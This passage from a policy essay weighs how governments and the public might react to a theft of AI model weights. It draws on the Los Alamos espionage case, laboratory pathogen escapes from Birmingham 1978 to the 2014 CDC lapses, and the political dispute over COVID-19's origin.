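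In both the Microsoft and Los Alamos cases, the stolen secrets belonged to the government, so officials had their own reason to ask who had been careless. Google owned the files that Ding took, and nobody in government had lost anything. Model weights also belong to the lab, which suggests that officials would be lenient with a lab that lost them. They would probably react more as they did to Microsoft if intelligence agencies depended on the stolen model. Some officials already describe frontier models as national assets, and the government uses these models itself.

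The type of theft also matters. In distillation, the copier uses the model as a customer, and the lab can plausibly claim that it could not tell him from other customers. Copying the weights requires getting past defences that the lab has described to investors and the public. China would take much of the initial anger, but members of Congress would ask about the lab's defences as soon as any of them found it useful, and Khanna has already asked some questions.

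Theft by a foreign state might lead to new security rules without a large public scandal. Three months after the Microsoft report, few Americans could have said what a signing key was, yet the changes went ahead. The risk is that Congress aims the rules at China when the weakness is in the labs. Sanctions on Alibaba would not stop a criminal group or a disgruntled employee. Still, fear of China is one of the few things Republicans and Democrats in Congress readily agree on, so a demand for better lab security may be more likely to pass as a measure against Beijing than as one against the AI industry. The public might not object. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that campaigns for American leadership in technology, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development down.

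### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

At Los Alamos, people who wanted a culprit found one among the lab's own employees. An AI lab that suspected China of copying its weights would probably also look for an insider, and it would have many Chinese-born employees to look at. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States.

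The Lee case may have made Americans more suspicious of Chinese Americans in general. In a 2001 survey for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, 32% of respondents thought that Chinese Americans were more loyal to China than to the United States, and 46% thought that Chinese Americans passing secrets to the Chinese government was a problem. Without a similar survey from before 1999, nobody can tell how much of this suspicion came from the affair.

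Suspicion of researchers with ties to China harms the country where they work. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding, often without success. Towards the end of the programme, Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. The true figure could be lower, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Yao Shunyu, an AI researcher who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's statements against China were about 40% of his reason for leaving.

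Embarrassment about the subject can harm security too. Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that when OpenAI warned him over his memo to the board, someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI disputes much of his account, but a lab where employees cannot raise the possibility of a foreign spy is about as badly placed as one where they suspect every colleague from Shanghai. A lab can limit who has access to the weights and require two people to approve any copying. These rules apply to everyone, so the lab does not have to guess at anyone's loyalty to enforce them.

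If investigators named the wrong person after a weight theft, the story would have the visible victim that the sceptic says it needs. Reporters could interview the family, describe the cell and follow the trial. Such coverage kept Lee's case in the news for a second year, but by then the public was arguing much more about what the government had done to him than about who had the tapes.

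## Pathogen escapes from laboratories

The Los Alamos affair lasted because people had a foreign state, and then a suspect, to blame. When a germ escapes from a laboratory, there is usually no thief, and people blame the institution that was supposed to contain it. Known escapes range from near misses to an influenza that spread round the world, so comparing them gives a rough test of the sceptic's premise that lasting attention needs visible victims.

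*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 known leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 killed someone. The paper examines seven well-known leaks in detail. This selection exaggerates how much attention leaks get, because those that passed unnoticed rarely become well known, and the cases below have the same bias.

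### Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, often used a darkroom one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, and doctors mistook her spots for a harmless rash or chickenpox until a hospital consultant diagnosed smallpox on 20 August. The last natural infection had occurred in Somalia the year before, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was close to declaring the disease eradicated.

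Health officials quarantined 260 people at once and vaccinated more than 500. Parker's father, who was 71, died in quarantine, apparently of cardiac arrest. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, took his own life while in quarantine at home. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered.

There was little doubt about where the virus had come from, and journalists tried hard to put the blame on Bedson and his staff. A government inquiry under the microbiologist R. A. Shooter found that the laboratory fell far short of the legal requirements and that several of its staff had no special training. Official advisers had inspected it twice and both times recommended that the smallpox work continue. Bedson had told the WHO that this work was declining, but it had increased because he was trying to finish before the laboratory closed.

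The case stayed in the news. The government delayed publishing Shooter's report until after the university's trial, but the leader of Parker's union leaked it to the press. The university stood trial in October 1979 on a charge of breaching safety law. Experts testified that the virus was very unlikely to have travelled up a service duct, as Shooter believed it had, and the court acquitted the university. Nobody has established how Parker caught the disease. Her husband received £25,000 in compensation in 1981. New regulations that year required British laboratories to notify the authorities before working with the most dangerous pathogens.

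In 1966 another photographer at the same medical school had caught a mild form of smallpox. Doctors took eight weeks to diagnose it, and at least twelve other people in the region fell ill, but there is no record of a formal inquiry into the source. This outbreak infected more people than the 1978 one but got far less attention, partly because it killed nobody and partly because smallpox was still common in parts of the world, so a few cases in England were less of a shock. The two outbreaks still support the sceptic quite well, because the 1978 outbreak stood out for the death of a woman whom people could name.

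### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg. According to Dhawan and colleagues, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours without a replacement. The spores drifted over a ceramics factory and the homes nearby, and at least 66 people died.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat from illegal stalls. They gave families false reports of how their relatives had died, and they culled more than a hundred stray dogs and other animals. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

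A Russian émigré magazine reported in November 1979 that an explosion at a military site had released deadly bacteria. The United States then accused the Soviet Union of violating the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. For the next decade the dispute was mostly confined to governments and specialists, and the specialists were divided. When Soviet doctors blamed contaminated meat in a 1988 presentation, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found their explanation plausible. But two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had led the region's Communist Party at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible.

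Meselson took a team to the city, where they interviewed the victims' families and worked out where each victim had been during the day. Their map, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the plant to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. Contaminated meat would not have caused illness in this pattern.

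The deaths caused no scandal inside the Soviet Union, where newspapers could not report the accident and nobody could safely denounce the people responsible. Interest abroad came mainly from the suspicion that Moscow was violating a treaty, and sympathy for the dead seems to have played little part. The false explanation lasted thirteen years even though dozens of families had lost someone. A company would find it easier to hide a theft that had killed nobody, though its employees could talk to reporters with much less fear than doctors in Sverdlovsk could.

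### The American lapses of 2014

On 5 June 2014 researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta tried to kill anthrax bacteria so that colleagues could study them in less secure rooms. The agency's director, Thomas Frieden, described the experiment in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. The researchers left the samples in acid for 24 hours. They also made a test plate from material that had spent only 10 minutes in the acid. The plate showed no growth after a day, so they sent the samples to their colleagues. On 13 June a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the plate.

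The longer treatment had probably killed the samples, but the CDC could not be sure. It recommended antibiotics for 81 employees and later concluded that only about half of them had been at any risk. No one became ill. The agency announced the exposure on 19 June. Independent experts thought it was the largest anthrax incident in an American laboratory in at least a decade, according to Salisbury Post's *CDC lab workers might have been exposed to anthrax* (2014).

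On 1 July 2014, workers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. There was no evidence that any had leaked, according to Pandora Report (2014). *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that the vials drew press coverage because only two laboratories in the world are allowed to hold the virus, one at the CDC and one in Russia.

Frieden then learned of a third lapse. In March the CDC's influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a harmless bird flu culture with H5N1, then shipped the culture to the Agriculture Department. H5N1 has killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The recipients discovered the mistake in May and told the laboratory, but Frieden did not hear about it until July. The CDC later attributed the delay partly to staff who did not understand the reporting rules.

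Frieden had closed the anthrax laboratory in June, and on 11 July he stopped all transfers of biological material out of the CDC's most secure laboratories. Three days later a congressional committee released a summary of the Agriculture Department's own investigation. *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems* (Stobbe, 2014) reports that the summary described expired disinfectants, dangerous germs in Ziploc bags and workers who had waited five days for a medical examination. Details like the Ziploc bags helped critics because anyone can see that carrying anthrax in one is unsafe. The equivalent mistake at an AI lab might be a badly written access rule, which someone would have to explain to the public.

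At the hearing on 16 July, Frieden called the lack of adequate procedures "totally unacceptable". He also listed older mistakes, including transfers of live anthrax and botulism bacteria in 2006, and admitted that the agency had corrected each one without addressing the pattern. The White House ordered government laboratories to stop work and review their safety, and it assigned two expert panels to work on the rules. On 17 October it paused new funding for some research on influenza and two other groups of viruses.

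Pollsters do not seem to have asked how closely Americans followed these incidents. The Washington Times (2014) reported that in late June, 28% were following problems with veterans' medical care and 21% were following the loss of some emails at the tax agency. It gave no figure for anthrax, which the poll may not have covered.

By October the disease on the public's mind was Ebola, which two nurses in Texas had caught from a patient. In the week of the funding pause, 49% of adults followed the Ebola story very closely, according to Pew Research Center's *Ebola ranks among highest in news interest since 2010* (2014). In May only 13% had closely followed the news about MERS, a deadly lung disease then spreading mostly in the Middle East. IVN's *In Wake of Ebola Scare, Public Opinion of CDC Drops* (2014) reported that the share of Americans who rated the CDC's work as good or excellent fell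 10 points to 50% between May 2013 and November 2014. IVN blamed the drop on the coverage of Ebola. The laboratory lapses came in the same period and may have contributed, but their effect can't be separated from Ebola's in the poll results.

### The quarrel over flu research

One objection is that the lapses mattered only because scientists were already fighting over something else. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces that fight to late 2011, when a federal advisory board reviewed two unpublished papers. In both studies, scientists had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The board first recommended that the journals leave out some details, then changed its mind.

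In January 2012 virologists agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services set seven conditions for funding this work. The dispute continued, and 56 scientists asked the European Commission that December to assess the risks and benefits, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

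After the lapses of 2014, scientists in the Cambridge Working Group urged a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. Its members included the lead researchers from the two ferret studies.

The terms of the October pause fit this quarrel much better than they fit the lapses. The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" projects that might make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. None of the three lapses had involved such research, so halting it would not have ensured that the anthrax was properly killed or that the NIH's cold room was emptied sooner. The government would probably not have chosen this remedy if critics had not been demanding it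 for years.

But the debate had gone on for almost three years without producing a compulsory halt. The government's document mentioned "recent U.S. biosafety incidents", and Epstein considers the pause a response to them. He contrasts it with another policy on risky research, released that September, which was not a response to the lapses because officials had already published a draft in 2013. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethics paper, lists both the mishaps and the growing debate as background to the pause. Most plausibly, the lapses led the government to act when it did, and the debate shaped its response. Fear of Ebola may also have contributed, though there is no direct evidence of this.

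The flu quarrel does not explain the rest of the official reaction. Congress held its hearing about anthrax, and the closures, the ban on transfers and the safety reviews all dealt with ordinary laboratory practice. In 2015 the US Army discovered that one of its sites in Utah had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories for years. The shipments had nothing to do with altered flu viruses and caused no known illness, but they too led to a congressional hearing and a moratorium. The CDC's mistakes of 2006 had brought no comparable reaction, which may have been because the quarrel had not yet begun or because the mistakes got little publicity.

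The government expected the pause to last less than a year. It ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department adopted a new review system.

A theft of model weights would also happen while people were already arguing about how fast companies should build powerful models and who should supervise them. If 2014 is a guide, officials would turn to existing proposals, some of which might have little to do with keeping the weights secure.

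### Seven escapes compared

Most of the figures below come from Dhawan and colleagues. Nobody has measured the coverage of all seven escapes in the same way, so the attention entries are rough estimates based on how long new developments kept appearing.

| Escape | Known harm | When the cause became known | How long attention lasted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu, 1977 | Worldwide epidemic, with widely varying estimates of deaths | Wide acceptance of a laboratory source by 2009–10, though the details remain in dispute | Little attention to the source at the time | No clear reform |
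| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | 1 death from smallpox, 1 mild case, 2 related deaths | Source within days, route never | About three years | New British rules on dangerous pathogens |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 deaths | 1992–94 | On and off for 15 years, mostly abroad | Pensions for victims' families, but no clear safety reform |
| SARS, Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003–04 | 13 infections, 1 death | Mostly within weeks | Some weeks | Chinese officials lost their posts; new biosafety rules in China and Singapore |
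| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, England, 2007 | 278 infected animals, 1,578 culled, losses of about £200 million | Site within days, which of its two laboratories never | About two months | Stricter inspection of animal-disease laboratories |
| Anthrax, flu and smallpox lapses, United States, 2014 | No illness | Within days for the anthrax, two months for the flu | About four months, mainly among officials and scientists | Closures, safety reviews, funding pause |
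| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | 10,528 positive tests, no reported deaths | About a month after the first cases | Briefly, during the COVID-19 pandemic | The vaccine plant lost its licence |

The number of victims is a poor guide to how much attention an escape received. The 1977 flu infected far more people than any other escape in the table. It was almost identical to strains from 1950, which suggests that someone had kept it in a freezer. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* describes a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial as the most likely source. Yet Western scientists avoided the subject for years because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues.

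In 1995, an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes carry between horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched one that a local laboratory used, and many investigators suspected an escape, though later outbreaks made some of them less certain. They argued about it mostly in scientific journals, and the 300 deaths received less public scrutiny than Janet Parker's.

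Seven cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and the sceptic never claimed that attention rises with the death toll. The sceptic's argument requires only one visible victim. The comparison suggests that people must also be able to connect the victim's injury to a laboratory while they still care. The press in Birmingham could make that connection at once, but the authorities in Sverdlovsk prevented it, and scientists took years to find it in Venezuela.

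Secrecy occurred in the United States as well as in the Soviet Union and China. In 1955 a faulty polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, paralysed 164 people, killed 10 and damaged confidence in vaccines far beyond the United States. A similar vaccine from another American company, Wyeth, caused 37 cases of polio. The report on the Wyeth vaccine stayed confidential, and the company avoided Cutter's notoriety.

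The SARS escapes caused only one death, but senior officials in Beijing lost their jobs over them. The disease had killed hundreds of people around the world in 2003, so nobody needed to explain why a new case was alarming. This fits Slovic's idea of signal value. The CDC's lapses also served as a warning, but mainly to people whose job was to respond to such warnings. They show that a near miss can change policy without holding the public's interest, and they do not refute the sceptic's claim about the public.

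### Where the comparison with weights holds

Small human errors cause most laboratory incidents, as they caused most of the recent lapses at AI companies. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved mistakes in procedure. Anthropic's unsecured store of files would also count as a mistake in procedure.

Outsiders also depend on laboratories to report themselves. Lists of pathogen exposures are incomplete partly for this reason, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. The contaminated flu sample shows that a report can stall inside an organisation even when nobody means to hide anything. Engineers at an AI lab might likewise notice an unusual data transfer weeks before executives learn that the data could have been the model's weights.

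Copies are hard to control in both fields. The NIH did not know that it still had smallpox virus, which had been in storage for about sixty years. A company that trains many models and runs them in several data centres could also lose track of an old copy. An escaped virus, like a copied file, is also hard to recall.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an escaped virus, a stolen model can do harm only if someone with suitable computers decides to run it. The thief may only want to study it or use it for ordinary work, in which case no one would be hurt. Anyone who did use it to cause harm would take some of the blame, whereas the smallpox laboratory had no one to share the blame with.

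Escaped pathogens often leave evidence of where they came from, but an attack using a stolen model might leave no such evidence. Janet Parker, who caught smallpox in Birmingham in 1978, worked above a smallpox laboratory. Most of the people who died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979 lived or worked downwind of a military plant. At Pirbright in 2007, investigators identified a 1967 strain of foot-and-mouth virus that no longer circulated anywhere in the world but was in use on the site.

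Outbreaks usually end, and the public can relax once officials announce it. Officials declared Birmingham free of smallpox on 16 October 1978, five weeks after Parker's death. Nobody could honestly announce that the danger from stolen weights was over. This might prolong the worry, but reporters would also have little to write about without new cases or an end date.

The most important difference for policy is who pays for the work. The government runs the CDC and the NIH and could order their laboratories to close, and the flu researchers relied on government grants. The 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens covers only government-funded research, and Epstein points out that extending it to private research would take new regulations or a new law. Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI. After a weight theft, the White House could cancel its contracts with the lab, but it could not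 stop the work by withholding grants, as it did with pathogen research in 2014.

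## The dispute over a laboratory origin of COVID-19

The longest-running argument about a laboratory escape is over the origin of COVID-19, which appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose Institute of Virology studied related bat coronaviruses. Nobody has shown whether the virus reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident, yet in 2026 American politicians were still holding hearings on the question and trying to punish people over it. The argument has lasted for reasons that could also apply to a stolen model, whichever side is right about the virus.

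### What each side relies on

Most virologists who study the question favour an animal origin. KIOS, an American public radio station, describes the main studies in *Animal spillover?* (2026). Two 2022 papers in *Science* mapped the earliest known cases and found they clustered around a Wuhan market that sold wild animals. A 2024 paper in *Cell* placed the virus and animals that could catch it in the same part of the market. Michael Worobey, a biologist who worked on this research, estimated that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, the chance of the first cluster appearing at the market would be 1 in 10,000. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the records of early cases came from Chinese officials, who may have looked hardest for cases near the market.

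Supporters of a laboratory origin point out that the outbreak began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory. They also cite DEFUSE, a 2018 proposal by American scientists and a colleague at the Wuhan institute. According to *Open the Files*, an opinion article on the progressive website Common Dreams, they proposed building bat coronaviruses and adding a feature that helps such viruses infect human cells. The virus that causes COVID-19 has this feature, unlike its closest known relatives. However, the Pentagon agency that received the proposal rejected it, and nobody has shown that the institute did the work anyway. More distantly related coronaviruses also have similar features naturally.

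A leak would not require engineering, since a researcher could have caught a wild virus while collecting samples. An American intelligence report declassified in 2023 found that some of the institute's researchers had probably not taken adequate precautions. The report found no direct evidence that the institute had held the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the pandemic, according to Al Jazeera. Almost all the intelligence agencies thought nobody had engineered the virus, and all of them rejected the idea that it was a biological weapon.

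The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens (SAGO) studied the origin of COVID-19 for more than three years. In June 2025 it concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but the WHO (2025) kept both animal and laboratory origins open because the group had not received much of the information it needed. Four of the 27 members did not put their names to the report. The other 23 repeated its conclusion in *COVID's origins* (2026), published in *Nature* that February.

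The American agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that is sympathetic to the laboratory theory, quotes an intelligence memo of 17 January 2025 that gives their positions.

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Energy Department | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Animal | Low in 2021, current level not public |
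| SAGO | Animal | No formal level |

In American intelligence reports, "low confidence" means the information is too thin or doubtful to support a firm conclusion, so counting the agencies on each side proves little. According to another memo Hart quotes, from October 2023, the intelligence council had "no specific action planned" on the first two items on its own list of information gaps.

### From dismissal to prosecution

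On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The organiser was Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed American grant money to the Wuhan institute. The letter did not mention this, and the journal published a fuller statement of his interests only 16 months later. The conservative outlet Blaze Media reported in *Scientists who rejected lab-leak theory publish second Lancet letter* that 24 of the 27 later signed a second letter defending a natural origin.

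In March 2020 five virologists argued in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* that no laboratory scenario was plausible. Private messages made public in 2023 showed that some of them had thought a laboratory escape quite likely a few weeks before publication. They say they changed their minds after finding the virus's unusual features in other viruses. Scientists ought to revise their views in this way, but readers in 2020 saw only the confident conclusion.

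Donald Trump blamed China for the pandemic in 2020, an election year, and in April his administration cancelled EcoHealth's grant. In a private note of March 2022, which Rational Ground's *New FOIA doc* reproduces, Anthony Fauci, then director of the federal institute for infectious diseases, traced "the entire controversy" to the tension between Trump and China. *Joe Biden's COVID Advisor Finally Admitted the Virus Came From a Lab* (2026), published by the conservative website Townhall, claims that Democrats would not accept the theory because Trump had asserted it. Both explain the dispute largely by who was making the claim, but neither explanation is complete, because scientists had raised the possibility of a laboratory origin with Fauci by early February 2020.

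The theory became respectable in the spring of 2021, a few months after Trump left office. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both explanations remained viable. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that three of the institute's researchers had gone to hospital in November 2019, though the intelligence agencies later judged that their symptoms could have had other causes. Soon afterwards, President Biden gave the agencies 90 days to investigate, and Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made. No decisive evidence had appeared, but it had become easier to ask the question without seeming to support Trump.

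After winning control of the House, Republicans began an inquiry in 2023. That February the *Journal* revealed the Energy Department's low-confidence conclusion, and in March Congress voted without objection to declassify what the agencies knew about the Wuhan institute. At a hearing in June 2024, Republicans questioned Fauci about the virus and his own institute's conduct. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Hearing Wrap Up*, the majority's account, accuses him of promoting a single explanation of the pandemic. Fauci testified that a leak was possible and that the idea was not in itself a conspiracy theory. In December the majority's final report concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory.

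Biden gave Fauci a pre-emptive pardon in January 2025, the same month the CIA announced its low-confidence judgment. In April the new Trump administration replaced government websites about COVID-19 with a page called *Lab Leak* (The White House, 2025). The page presented a laboratory leak as "the true origins" of the virus, although the agencies still disagreed about it. On 5 May Trump signed an executive order on risky biological research.

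The dispute intensified in 2026. In April the Justice Department announced charges against David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci, for hiding emails about coronavirus research. In June the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents and accused Fauci of lying to Congress, which he has denied. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion.

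On 29 July Fauci appeared before a Senate committee chaired by Rand Paul, a Republican who has pursued him for years, and declined to answer more than a hundred questions. A week later the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt, according to WUSF's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026). It left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute him. In November the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, asked *Nature* to investigate whether Fauci and two others had secretly helped write *Proximal Origin*. Kristian Andersen, who co-wrote the paper, denied this. The Los Angeles Times column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) found only one documented edit, a suggestion by one of the two others to replace "unlikely" with "improbable".

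Politicians are divided a little less neatly than the committee votes suggest. Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's response to COVID-19, told CNN in August 2026 that he had come to think a laboratory leak was more likely, but added that "no one in the United States knows for sure."

### What Americans believe

In March 2020, nearly three in ten Americans thought that someone had made the virus in a laboratory, according to Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab*. Later polls found that many more believed in a laboratory origin, but the questions in those polls were different.

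YouGov asked whether it was definitely or probably true that the virus originated in a Chinese laboratory. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab* reported a poll by Harvard and Politico that gave people a choice between a laboratory leak and an infected animal. Morning Consult's *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again* also compared the two explanations, and many respondents had no opinion.

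| Date | Poll | All adults choosing a laboratory | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–1 June 2021 | YouGov | 58% | 43% | 77% |
| 22–27 June 2021 | Harvard and Politico | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| Late February 2023 | Morning Consult | 44% | 32% | 67% |
| March 2023 | YouGov | 66% | 53% | 85% |

The 22-point gap between the two 2023 polls probably has more to do with the questions than with a change in opinion. People who are unsure can agree that a statement is "probably true", but many will choose "don't know" if a poll offers it. YouGov's articles also give different figures for May 2020, 49% in the 2021 article and 54% in the 2023 article, so belief rose by either nine points or about five in the year when the theory became respectable.

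News did change some people's minds. Morning Consult repeated its question about a week later, after the Energy Department's conclusion had become public. The share of Democrats choosing a leak rose 10 points to 42%, and the share of Republicans rose five points to 72%, according to Morning Consult's *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* (2023). Only about half the public had heard of the report. Many Democrats were apparently willing to accept the theory when it came from Biden's government.

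Some people who believe COVID-19 came from a laboratory think it was released deliberately rather than through a lapse. In the YouGov poll of 2021, 24% thought the virus had been created in a laboratory and released on purpose, while 18% thought it had been created in one and escaped by accident, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most now believe China made virus* (2021). The larger group saw the pandemic as an attack, and many people might likewise think of a weapon when they hear "stolen AI model".

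By May 2025, the share of people who told YouGov they believed the virus came from a laboratory had fallen to 57%, although the White House had endorsed the theory in April. Mahoning Matters reported that 60% of respondents in the same survey had little or no trust in what the government said about the origin, including 55% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans. The official account had changed several times by then, so people could distrust it for opposite reasons.

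### Whether voters care

Almost two-thirds of Democrats and of Republicans said in a Harvard and Politico poll that investigating the origin was extremely or very important, according to the blog Coloring the News (2021), which quoted Politico. This is weaker evidence of public concern than it looks, because the pollsters raised the subject themselves. Hardly anyone would tell a pollster that finding the cause of a pandemic was unimportant, and respondents did not have to weigh the investigation against issues such as prices or crime.

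Exit polls are an imperfect test of whether the dispute over COVID-19's origin affected votes, because pollsters asked about the pandemic rather than its origin. In 2020, 17% of voters chose the pandemic from a short list as the issue that mattered most to their vote. In 2024, pollsters left it off the list. There is little sign that the dispute over the origin decided many votes in either year.

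The dispute has therefore continued mainly among politicians, officials, scientists and the press, while most of the public believes one side without giving it much thought. Nyhan found a similar gap in his work on presidential scandals. An AI lab could face years of subpoenas over a theft that most voters rarely think about.

### What kept the dispute alive

The dispute continues because the origin of the virus is unresolved. According to the 2023 intelligence memo, evidence that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would weigh significantly in favour of a laboratory origin. China has not provided the information that might show this. It has also withheld hundreds of early viral sequences and details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. An infected animal from the market could have come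 close to settling the question in favour of a natural origin, but the authorities cleared the market before most of the animals were tested.

Government secrecy has done more than uncertainty to keep the dispute in the news, because each release of records gives reporters a new event to cover. The source of the 1977 flu was also uncertain, but few people cared. A memo on the CIA's position came out in June 2026 after a lawsuit, and a version with fewer redactions followed in November. The newly visible words included "CIA has low confidence in this judgment," a point the CIA had made publicly almost two years earlier.

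The *Lancet* letter treated a possible accident as a conspiracy theory before anyone had investigated it, and its organiser had a stake in the answer. This gave people who later suspected a leak reason to complain about the experts as well as the laboratory. In a survey for America's New Majority Project, a conservative advocacy group, 60% of voters thought it likely that government officials had tried to cover up the possibility of a leak, as did 42% of Democrats. The question's wording invited suspicion, but the belief evidently extended beyond one party.

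Misconduct over records is also much easier to prove than the origin of a virus. Morens had used a private Gmail account to hide his correspondence with Daszak from people who requested it under public records law, according to CBS News' *Ex-adviser at Fauci's NIAID indicted for allegedly attempting to hide records*. Daszak had sent him two bottles of wine and a note thanking him for his "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". Etzel (2026) reported in *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy* that Morens pleaded guilty in August 2026 to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. His guilt gave people who believed in a cover-up a real example of one, though it is not evidence that the virus leaked.

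All of this gave politicians material, and they chose when to use it. The House inquiry began when Republicans won the majority, and the White House adopted the theory when Trump returned to office. Becoming a committee chairman allowed Paul to call Fauci as a witness. Fauci was also a useful opponent because most Americans recognized him and many already disliked him for his advice on masks and lockdowns. Partisan use cannot be fully separated from the other causes, but the timing suggests that without it the dispute would have continued mostly in scientific journals, as the argument over the 1995 Venezuelan epidemic did.

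### Rules and punishments

The possibility of a leak prompted some safety measures. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on dangerous pathogen research, though officials had started the review that led to it in early 2020, before the dispute became widespread.

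Trump's order of May 2025 came one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused such research in the United States until a new policy was ready, and allowed the government to bar institutions that broke the rules from federal grants for up to five years. The White House had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and missed that deadline. The order also called for a plan to cover privately funded research, the part most relevant to AI labs.

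None of these measures depended on knowing where the virus came from. A funding rule is sensible if a leak *could* have caused a pandemic, so the government can write one while the agencies disagree about the origin. The uncertainty therefore helped to produce rules, and much of their content came from the earlier dispute over flu research.

Withholding records led mainly to demands for more records, such as the declassification law of 2023. Anger at the experts who had closed ranks, and at Fauci in particular, led to hearings, a contempt vote and the letter to *Nature*. These seem unlikely to make a laboratory safer. The government also cut EcoHealth off from federal funding for failing to supervise the work in Wuhan properly, which punished EcoHealth but also enforced a safety condition.

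The treatment of Ralph Baric is harder to defend. Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, had helped to find treatments for COVID-19 and to test a vaccine. The health department removed him from his grants and in May 2026 suspended him from federal contracts, and the university soon announced his retirement. Haslam's *11 Seconds of UNC Silence* quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that nobody had ever offered clear evidence that Baric's work helped to start the pandemic. *How Conspiracy Theories About Covid's Origins Are Hampering Our Ability*, an allAfrica article that shares its authors with *Proximal Origin*, complains that attacks on researchers make it harder to prevent the next pandemic. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a scientist who expects to be accused may well avoid the subject.

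### Twenty million deaths

A sceptic about weight theft can fairly reply that COVID-19 is a poor precedent. The pandemic killed an estimated 20 million people, according to The Express Tribune's *WHO says all Covid origin theories still open* (2025), closed schools and businesses, and disrupted nearly everyone's life. Nobody would have held six years of hearings about a virus that had made only three laboratory workers ill, so the dispute shows only that an argument about a lapse can last when there are victims everywhere.

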